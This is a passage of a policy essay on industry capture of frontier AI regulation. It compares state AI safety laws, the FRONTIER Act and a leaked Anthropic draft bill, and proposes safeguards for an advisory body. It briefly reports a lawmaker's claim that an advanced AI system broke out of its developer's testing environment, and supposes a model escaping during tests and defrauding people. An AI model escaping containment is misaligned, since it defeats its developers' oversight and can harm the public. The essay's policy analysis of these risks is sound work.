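The public knows little about how the companies and the task force settled the terms. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. One vice chair, Emil Michael, is a former Uber executive, and another, Scott Kupor, came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI. FACA generally exempts groups that consist only of federal officials, so the task force may never have to publish minutes of what companies requested. No document shows whether the companies asked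 for "aim to hold" instead of "hold".

### What the state laws require

*Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the technology policy think tank FPF, compares the three state laws with the draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) released in June 2026.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | June federal draft |
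|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yes | Yes, every six months by a licensed auditor |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation per day |

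A safety framework is a company's own account of how it will identify and reduce catastrophic risks. It plays the same role as a self-driving company's safety self-assessment, except that AI developers have to publish their frameworks. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's will in January 2027. Illinois enacted its law in July 2026 and will require the audits from 2028.

None of these states requires a permit to release a model, so California regulates frontier AI more lightly than robotaxis. Its motor vehicle department could take Cruise's driverless cars off the road by suspending a permit, but SB 53 doesn't require AI companies to hold one. An AI company that hid a serious incident could face a $1 million fine, which is tiny for a company with billions in revenue.

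### The 2025 moratorium and the December order

The first big attempt to override state AI laws was much broader than any of the self-driving bills. In 2025, House Republicans used a budget bill to propose a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws that restricted AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Supporters offered to cut the moratorium to five years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it from the bill.

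The self-driving bills offered new federal duties in return for weaker state powers, but the moratorium offered no federal safety rules. It also threatened state laws on many subjects other than catastrophic risk, which gave child safety groups, civil rights groups and state officials of both parties a reason to fight it together.

Trump then issued an executive order on December 11, 2025. It told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, it adds, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal law already displaces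 state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with it. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that neither the president nor the commission can override state law.

The pressure may have worked in Colorado anyway. The state's 2024 law dealt mainly with discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring. xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

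This case fits the first two questions of the capture test fairly well, because xAI challenged the law and the state weakened it. It is less clear whether the challenge caused the change. Polis stated reservations when he signed the original law, and legislators had delayed it before either lawsuit, so Colorado might have rewritten it anyway. An administration that shares a company's aims can also make the company look more powerful than it is.

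### The Obernolte and Trahan bills

Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would preempt state laws. According to LawAI, a research group on AI law, Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had motivated her to join him. So a new and alarming capability, in addition to any lobbying, helped bring about the deal.

Their 269-page draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a document from Trahan's office described the California, New York and Illinois laws as "federalized". The draft did not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected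 that the draft turned a floor for state law into a federal ceiling.

In July the two sponsors introduced a revised version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office (2026) promised a uniform standard to prevent a "patchwork" of state rules, the same argument self-driving companies had made at ACAT. ARI judged the bill better than the earlier proposal but still in need of critical changes (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026).

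The new bill would displace state laws on disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports. States could still pass laws to protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. Its preemption is narrower than the June draft's, but it no longer expires after three years and would be permanent unless Congress changed it.

The bill would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow their own safety frameworks. Very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether their precautions are adequate.

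Suppose a company says in its framework that it will ask each new model ten questions about making a biological weapon. The first auditor would check that the company asked them, and the second would assess whether ten were enough. NHTSA's voluntary self-assessments included no evaluation of whether a company's precautions were adequate.

The licensed reviewers would have a reason to be strict. They would have to prove their independence from the AI industry, and could lose their licences if models they approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. A reviewer could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored.

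The bill also has weaknesses that could favour companies:

- Officials could raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. If training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold and escape the rules.
- Developers would have up to a year to publish frameworks and hire auditors, while the preemption section has no delayed start. State duties could end months before the federal ones begin.
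- States could not impose "new" obligations on developers. The bill does not define the word, so a court might have to decide whether it covers a law that already exists, such as SB 53.

The second weakness resembles the main objection to the self-driving bills, that they would have displaced state rules before any federal rules existed. Here the gap would be much shorter if officials meet the firm 180-day deadline for writing most of the rules.

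The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that it went to two House committees on July 23. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on their own draft, which would create a duty of care for AI companies, override state laws and let the government block unsafe models.

On November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would survive. That would remove most of the danger to existing state laws, but it would also give companies much less of the uniformity they want. Democrats will control the House from January, so her version has a better chance than it did in July. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the midterm elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks they could bring a federal standard and tougher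 oversight.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. The draft contains the exact wording the company proposed, which allows an unusually clear answer to the first question of the capture test.

Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would require outside evaluators and displace state laws on the same three subjects. The FRONTIER text and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) show how the two differ.

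| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can evaluate the largest developers | Organisations that the Commerce Department licenses | Organisations that certify themselves |
| Who can stop a dangerous model | The Secretary of Commerce, by order | A federal court, if Commerce persuades it |
| How a court treats the department's view | Upholds a final order unless it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful | Decides every question "without deference" |
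| Later standards | Commerce writes and updates rules | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for a safe model |

Both texts would let developers pay for outside review. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic's draft would not let the payment depend on the result. But a company could still choose an evaluator with a reputation for leniency. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that, without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome checks at the lowest price.

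The blocking power drew the angriest criticism. Under Anthropic's draft, a court would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thought it would probably be harder to stop a dangerous model under the draft than under existing law.

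Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce halt a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and courts generally could not review that order until the Secretary made it final. An official with a grudge could seriously harm a company in that time. But preventing misuse of this power does not require self-certified evaluators or a ban on future standards, and those provisions would have saved Anthropic and its competitors trouble. Hashim also credits the draft with better provisions than FRONTIER's on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research.

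Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft translated the company's published ideas into legislative language because officials wanted to see them as a bill. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this explanation in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* but was not persuaded by it. Cimino admitted that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In December, Amodei said he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

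Congress did not adopt Anthropic's draft, so the draft fails the second question of the capture test. The carmakers' bills in Michigan became law, but Anthropic's text was made public before anyone had introduced it, and knowledgeable critics criticized it in detail within days. If Politico had not obtained the text, some of its wording might have entered a bill with no sign of its source.

### Where AI companies disagree

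The companies have different interests, and they oppose each other fairly often:

- In March 2025, OpenAI asked the federal government to shield AI companies from state laws in return for a voluntary partnership. Three months later, Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium.
- Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI wanted the state to treat companies as compliant if they had signed up to comparable federal or European arrangements.
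- OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign any of it.
- In 2026, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have limited developers' liability for catastrophes if they met certain conditions. Anthropic opposed it.

They also back different politicians, and have given far more than General Motors gave to the sponsors of its state bills. OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz helped fund a political group that raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

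These disputes make it harder for one company to write the law for everyone, as Google's objections did in Michigan, but they offer less protection where the companies agree. OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's draft would both have displaced state laws, though Anthropic's would have replaced them with federal duties. A company may also support a rule because it already complies. Anthropic already had a published safety framework when it endorsed SB 53, so the law would require fewer changes from it than from a competitor without one. Waymo was in a similar position when it supported the collection of mileage data.

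### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference is in the powers and data regulators started with. NHTSA could order recalls and demand crash reports long before anyone built a robotaxi. It also had decades of statistics on human drivers. CAISI has no recall power, and much of its testing depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. In June 2026, Trump ordered a system for reviewing new frontier models before release, but that is voluntary too. A regulator in this position depends on developers for evidence and sometimes for access to the product, which makes information capture more likely. Wei and colleagues' interviewees raised this concern in 2024.

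The FRONTIER Act would fix part of this problem by creating an office with real powers, but the office might rely heavily on companies at first. It would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and the largest developers have already written theirs. With so little time, officials would probably start from those documents. But they would have to publish proposed rules and take comments, so any industry influence would be easier to trace than in NHTSA's guidance.

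Road harms are frequent and local, which helped people outside the industry notice them. Firefighters saw robotaxis block their engines, and insurers and hospitals dealt with crashes. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Nobody can measure such a risk by waiting for enough cases. By the method Kalra and Paddock used for driving, it would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the risk is no higher than 1% a year. Regulators will have to rely on tests and expert judgment, and many of the experts work for the developers, which makes capture more likely. Capture would also be harder to prove afterwards, because the fourth question of the test, whether the public was worse off, may have no measurable answer until a disaster happens.

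Many harms from AI are common, such as fraud and chatbots giving children dangerous advice. Families, police and state officials can see these harms without a company's help. The FRONTIER Act leaves much of their regulation to the states, so the comparison with cars works better for them than for catastrophic risk.

The small number of frontier AI firms probably makes capture more likely in private negotiations, such as those over the accord's deadlines, and somewhat less likely once a proposal is public. A handful of companies can coordinate their lobbying more easily than a hundred can, and each gains enough from a favourable law to pay for a serious campaign. They also employ a large share of the people who know how to train a frontier model. But a few companies are easier to inspect, and the public is more likely to notice what they ask for. Frontier AI also has many outside specialists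 who read draft bills closely. Self-driving policy had expert critics too, such as Cummings and Koopman, but its most effective opponents in Congress were unions, trial lawyers and state officials.

Fast technical change gives companies a good argument against detailed rules, since a test that suits one model may be useless for the next. It also leaves officials dependent on whoever understands the newest systems. Regulators should therefore be able to update their rules, which is why Hashim considered Anthropic's ban on later standards one of the draft's worst features. But rapid change also produces incidents that alter the politics. When the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, Representative Erin Houchin said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Hashim thinks that a summer of such incidents made stronger regulation possible by October.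 The Tempe crash had a similar effect on the Senate's self-driving bill in 2018. Such attention makes capture less likely while it lasts.

A state can keep robotaxis off its roads or remove them later, but people use frontier models over the internet, and a company cannot easily train a separate model for each state. That makes the case for a national standard stronger than it is for cars. It also lets one demanding state influence what a company does everywhere. This is especially true of California, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters. If Congress removed such a state's powers and left federal officials with weak ones, nobody in the United States would be well placed to replace the lost powers.

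National security is the hardest difference to judge. It gives the government its own expertise, because intelligence agencies can study cyberattacks and weapons without relying on AI companies. It also gives officials reasons to be strict that are unrelated to what industry wants. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department shows that the government can hurt a leading developer when it chooses to. But the military and intelligence agencies also buy these companies' products and want them to stay ahead of China's, so officials may hesitate to slow the companies down even when nobody has lobbied. Security is also a legitimate reason to keep meetings and test results secret, since they may reveal dangerous capabilities, but the same secrecy would hide improper favours to industry.

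## Which rules would make a frontier AI advisory body harder for industry to dominate?

Developers know more about their models than anyone in government does, so an agency that regulates frontier AI will need their advice. An advisory body can collect that advice in public, where others can dispute it. Nine rules could make it harder for companies to control such a body. Nobody has tested them on frontier AI, so the table shows how much each one relies on evidence and how much on reasoning.

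| Rule | Basis | Where the support comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Cap industry's seats | Reasoning | Too few comparable committees to show an effect |
| Separate independent experts from representatives | Evidence | Votes on FDA drug panels |
| Disclose funding and equity | Mixed | The same panels, where disclosure rarely led members to stand aside |
| Publish minutes and signed dissents | Some evidence | The records of ACAT and TTAC |
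| Make the agency answer by a deadline | Some evidence | NHTSA's reply to the NTSB |
| Protect members from dismissal and neglect | Mostly reasoning | Many documented dismissals, but no proven remedy |
| Give the body staff and access to data | Some evidence | NTSB crash investigations |
| Put an expiry date on voluntary measures | Reasoning | NHTSA's crash-reporting order is a partial warning |
| Preempt state law only once a federal standard is in force | Mostly reasoning | Existing vehicle law works this way |

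### Who gets a seat

A cap would limit companies, trade associations and investors to a fixed share of the seats, such as the third they held on TTAC. They would then need support from other members to pass anything. Three DOT committees are too few to show whether a lower industry share leads to better advice.

The FDA went further in April 2025 and announced that it would limit employees of the companies it regulates from serving as official committee members, where the law allows. Companies can still attend and present their views, and MedTech Dive noted that the agency may make exceptions in "rare circumstances". A common reading of a 1997 law requires an industry representative on newer committees, according to BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won't 'Move the Needle Much'*.

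The FDA may have restricted the wrong members by targeting industry representatives, whose interests are at least obvious to everyone in the room. Those representatives already had no vote, and critics were more concerned about conflicts of interest among the scientific members, as MedPath's *FDA Restricts Industry Representatives on Advisory Committees to Restore Public Trust* reported. The studies of drug-panel votes support those critics, because they found that experts with a financial tie to one company tended to vote for it.

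Opponents of a cap argue, with some justification, that rules written without companies turn out to be unworkable. Companies were right that NHTSA's one-day crash deadline and duplicate reports did little good, and officials could make similar mistakes with AI, for example by requiring a test that the newest models make meaningless. A member who sees drafts can point out such a mistake before the vote, while a witness may only get to answer questions. This justifies giving companies some seats, but not most of them. A cap also does not limit private lobbying, and a company that loses its seat may do more of it.

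Companies could instead hold nonvoting seats, as they did at the FDA. But in July 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation prohibited such seats on its committees unless a statute or the president requires them. An AI advisory body under similar rules would need Congress or the president to create them.

A cap will achieve little if companies can fill the remaining seats with professors who favor them. The second rule therefore reserves some seats for independent experts, who serve as special government employees. On the drug panels, the bias appeared among members tied to a single company, so it matters most to exclude people who depend on one developer. Excluding everyone with industry ties would leave very few people who understand frontier models.

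The weak point in DOT's conflict-of-interest restrictions is that an ethics official can waive them by certifying in writing that the need for someone's services outweighs the potential conflict. In a field as small as frontier AI, officials could come to rely on waivers, so they should publish each one with its reasons.

Disclosure rules have a similar gap. Special government employees report their finances to ethics officials, usually in confidence, and representatives generally do not have to report at all. An OpenAI executive's employer is public knowledge, but an advocacy group or university centre may receive money from a developer without the public knowing. A better rule would make every member publicly disclose research grants, shares, consulting fees, free computing and early access to models, though some good candidates would refuse to reveal so much. Members may also disclose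 a conflict and do nothing more about it. Members of the FDA's drug panels often disclosed conflicts but rarely recused themselves. The rule should therefore also restrict members with conflicts, for example by barring them from voting on matters involving a company that pays them.

### Minutes, dissents and replies

DOT's rules already require detailed minutes, which the chair must certify within 90 days, but the minutes need not identify who made each argument. ACAT's minutes omitted speakers' names for its most candid discussion. An AI body should also record votes by name and publish successive drafts, so outsiders can see when a company's objection changed the text.

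The Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee (TTAC) had the good idea of inviting all 30 members to write signed comments on every chapter of its report, but only six wrote any. Bryant Walker Smith, the vice chair, wrote five of the 16 comments, and nobody from a union wrote one. Nat Beuse of Aurora abstained on the AI chapter without a comment explaining why. A stronger rule would require anyone who votes no or abstains to give a short signed reason.

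A drawback of public meetings is that members may speak less freely and settle their differences in private calls beforehand, though TTAC's members haggled over individual words on a livestream.

The agency should also have to respond to the advisory body's recommendations. TTAC's apparently received no public response, and DOT's current rules set no deadline for one. A law could give the agency 90 days to accept or reject each recommendation in writing, with reasons, as DOT already must for NTSB recommendations. NHTSA's letter declining to require safety self-assessments, for example, gave reasons that outsiders could examine and dispute.

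The deadline did not change NHTSA's position, and an agency can meet one with an empty reply. Alexander Love's study of federal rules found that agencies often mention comments without acting on them. Answering a long report also takes a lot of staff time, so the body might mark about five recommendations as priorities and accept slower replies to the rest.

### Dismissal and neglect

The Secretary can dismiss DOT's committee members for any reason. DOT cannot terminate a committee created by law, but it can declare the committee "administratively inactive" and stop running it if DOT decides that the costs outweigh the value. A law creating an AI body should therefore fix staggered terms, meeting dates and a minimum budget, and allow members to be dismissed only for misconduct or neglect of duty.

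Lawsuits are a poor substitute for clear terms in the law. In June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the federal vaccine advisory committee and chose replacements. The American Academy of Pediatrics and others sued, and in March 2026 a judge issued a preliminary injunction, according to Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026). The order kept Kennedy's choices off the committee but left the country without a working one. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) describes the appeal hearing that October, where a government lawyer complained that the committee could not meet because the judge might block any new appointees too. Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reported that one appeal judge could not tell what authority the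 order rested on.

Protecting members from dismissal would keep a new president from replacing them, though voters can reasonably expect a new president to choose new advisers. It would also protect a body that a previous president had filled with industry allies. Staggered terms are a fair compromise, since each administration would appoint some members but could not replace everyone at once.

### Staff, data and the agenda

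Staff support may matter more than a few extra seats. TTAC's members were unpaid, and Smith thanked subcommittee leaders for working nights and weekends. Nine named DOT employees helped the committee, including five from the Volpe Center, the department's transport research centre. Under the 2026 rules, members must prepare the reports themselves, and a committee needs special approval for help from Volpe and a written justification for more than one full-time employee.

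When volunteers do the drafting, members whose employers have staff to spare have an advantage. On TTAC's safety innovation subcommittee, the carmakers' association and Consumer Reports each had three people, while the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund had one. Large advocacy groups can match industry's staffing, but smaller ones may struggle to. An AI body with its own engineers and writers would depend less on volunteers.

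Access to data is just as important. The NTSB can demand evidence when it investigates a crash, and an advisory body could ask the agency it advises to use similar powers on its behalf. Staff and secure data would cost far more than ACAT's $41,244, and the staff might come to dominate the members or want jobs at the companies they study. Still, they would have no duty to a developer while working for the body.

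Whoever writes an advisory body's questions also has influence. The FDA usually poses specific questions to its panels, and DOT officials framed TTAC's. But TTAC itself suggested one of its four subjects, innovation for safety. An AI body should also be free to suggest subjects, so that officials cannot prevent it from considering an awkward topic such as preemption.

### Expiry dates and preemption

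The last two rules limit what companies can gain from delay while an advisory body deliberates. Under the first, a voluntary measure such as the White House accord would lapse on a set date unless officials replaced it with a binding rule or publicly justified keeping it. Voluntary self-assessments for self-driving cars have lasted since 2017 without officials doing either.

An expiry date helps only if the right terms apply after it passes. If a pledge just ends on that date, a company that dislikes it can wait it out. It would be better for the pledge's terms to become mandatory until the agency finishes a rule. Companies might then refuse to volunteer for anything. Carmakers had a similar worry in 2016, that a voluntary letter could become compulsory. Officials can also renew a measure without changing it, as NHTSA sought to do with its crash-reporting order in 2026.

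The other rule would let states keep their AI laws on a subject until a federal standard on that subject takes effect. Vehicle law already works roughly this way. Until then, state rules would differ, which is awkward for a company that offers one model nationwide. More seriously, companies would have a reason to lobby for a quick, weak standard, because even a weak one would displace the state laws. Congress could reduce that risk by setting a minimum level of protection that the standard must meet, or by letting stricter state laws survive.

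### TTAC's seats on a frontier AI body

Suppose Congress creates a 30-member body with the same mix of seats as TTAC:

| Seats | TTAC | Frontier AI body |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Companies and trade associations | Two frontier developers, a chipmaker, a cloud company, two trade associations and four businesses that use AI |
| 7 | Independent experts | Specialists in testing, security, biology, statistics and accident investigation |
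| 6 | State, territorial and local officials | Officials who enforce the California, New York and Illinois laws, a state attorney general, a public health director and an emergency manager |
| 5 | Safety, consumer, disability and privacy groups | AI safety, child safety, consumer, disability and privacy groups |
| 2 | Unions | Unions for office workers and public employees |

Only two developers get seats because only two of TTAC's members came from firms whose main business was automated driving. The seats should rotate, since a permanent one would give its holder an advantage over competitors. (TTAC would now exceed DOT's limit of 25 members for new committees without a compelling need. At that size, the same proportions give industry eight seats, the experts six, officials five, advocacy groups four and unions two.)

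Suppose someone proposes that developers report how many tasks their AI agents perform, so that officials can calculate how often incidents happen, the AI equivalent of TTAC's request for mileage. With everyone voting, the proposal needs 16 votes. If all ten industry members oppose it, five of the seven experts could join them to force a tie, which would defeat it. A one-third cap on industry seats will not prevent this if five of those experts depend on developers.

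An AI advisory body would also be harder for industry to dominate if it decided by majority vote and allowed signed dissents. On contested points, TTAC settled for asking NHTSA to "evaluate" something. An AI body that worked the same way might recommend only that officials "consider" collecting task counts. Under majority voting, a firm recommendation to collect them could pass 19 to 11. In the dissents, one developer might write that exact counts would reveal its sales, and a start-up might object that nobody has defined a "task". Officials could respond by publishing the counts in broad ranges and defining the term, so the companies would improve the rule without blocking it.

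#### Finding seven independent experts

Researchers can depend on AI companies for grants, early access to models and future jobs. The advisory body could first seek members from other fields, such as aviation investigators, drug-trial statisticians, insurance actuaries and biologists at government laboratories. They know how to judge evidence about dangerous products, though they would need help understanding how the models work.

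Perhaps three of the seven members should be experts with first-hand knowledge of frontier models. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, considers three safeguards for private certifiers that would also work here: requiring people to sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the board, and capping the proportion of staff who come from industry. An advisory body could admit former developers only after a year away from the industry and never let them hold most of the expert seats.

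Money from public research agencies could replace some company grants. Access to models is harder to replace, and a researcher who criticises a developer may worry about losing it. The law could require developers to give the body's experts access through the agency, so that no company could withdraw it as punishment. The prospect of a future job with a developer is the most difficult problem. A one-year ban on joining a developer after serving would help, but that is a lot to ask of unpaid members like TTAC's, so the experts should receive a salary.

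#### Handling confidential safety data

Some safety test results could help an attacker, and others contain trade secrets. DOT bars its committees from receiving or discussing trade secrets without consent from the department's lawyers. Under the same rule, an AI body might have to assess safety tests it could not read.

One solution is to let the staff and four of the experts, none with ties to a developer, read the full results in a secure room. The two developers' representatives would be excluded because they compete with the companies whose data they would see. The readers would report to the full body and publish a summary. The public could learn that a company's biological-weapons test was too easy without seeing the questions. A company could ask to remove a specific passage, but it would have to give a reason, and the agency would decide.

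The other 26 members would have to trust the four who had read the data. They would at least know if those four disagreed, because each could sign a dissent that left out the secret details.

Ball would prefer a neutral private organisation to handle sensitive information, partly because companies may fear that a regulator would use it against them. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded his example, the Frontier Model Forum. It may be a good place for developers to share warnings with one another, but it is not independent enough to judge those developers.

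### Alternatives to an advisory body

Some critics would have the government hire more engineers instead of forming a committee. In-house experts can read confidential data, question companies every day and stay after a committee's charter would have expired. Ball doubts that Congress would pay for them. In 2025 he pointed to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips and was short of money despite support from both parties. But he acknowledges that, by most accounts, the British and American AI safety institutes had recruited capable people. A well-staffed agency would rely less on a committee for technical facts, though it could still use one to hear from people the technology affects.

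Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a more ambitious alternative, in which the government chooses a safety outcome and licenses several private regulators to achieve it. Each developer must hire one. For example, a government expert group on biological weapons would license testing firms only if their methods gave high confidence that a model did not help terrorists make certain toxins. The firms would compete on cost and efficiency, and would lose their licences if they failed to deliver the required safety.

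Hadfield and Clark warn that a private regulator might go easy on developers to win their business. They cite the credit-rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and the underfunded oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. They also accept that the government would still need in-house experts to check the private regulators.

Frontier AI is not well suited to competition between licensed regulators, because regulators need plenty of customers to compete for. Hadfield and Clark warn that two or three companies would be too few. They also hope that the government could oversee five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, but this would help little when only a handful of companies build frontier models. Clark co-founded Anthropic, whose draft bill would have let evaluators certify themselves, which would remove the government licence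 that the proposal depends on.

Ball's version is voluntary. A developer that passed a private certifier's yearly audit would be protected from injury and property lawsuits over what its customers do with its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the government revoked a certifier's licence, every company that certifier covered would lose this protection, so careful companies would have a reason to avoid a lax certifier. Ball calls this a "blunt instrument", and it may be too blunt, because if most leading developers used the same certifier, officials would be reluctant to expose the whole industry to lawsuits over one company's failure.

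Others would rely on those lawsuits. A judge and jury are harder to lobby than an agency, and the threat of damages gives companies a reason to be careful even where no rule exists. Ball objects to making developers pay for customers' misuse, since nobody sues the telephone company when a fraudster makes a call. He also worries that jurors with no expertise would write the first AI safety standards, and notes that only about half of the money from such cases reaches victims. But he would still hold a developer liable if its model escaped during the developer's own tests and defrauded people.

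The telephone comparison is weaker for AI because a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, while a telephone company cannot easily screen every call. Even so, lawsuits are a poor main defence against catastrophe. They come after the harm, and a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns. A developer that expects any major disaster to bankrupt it has little financial reason to spend more on preventing the worst one.
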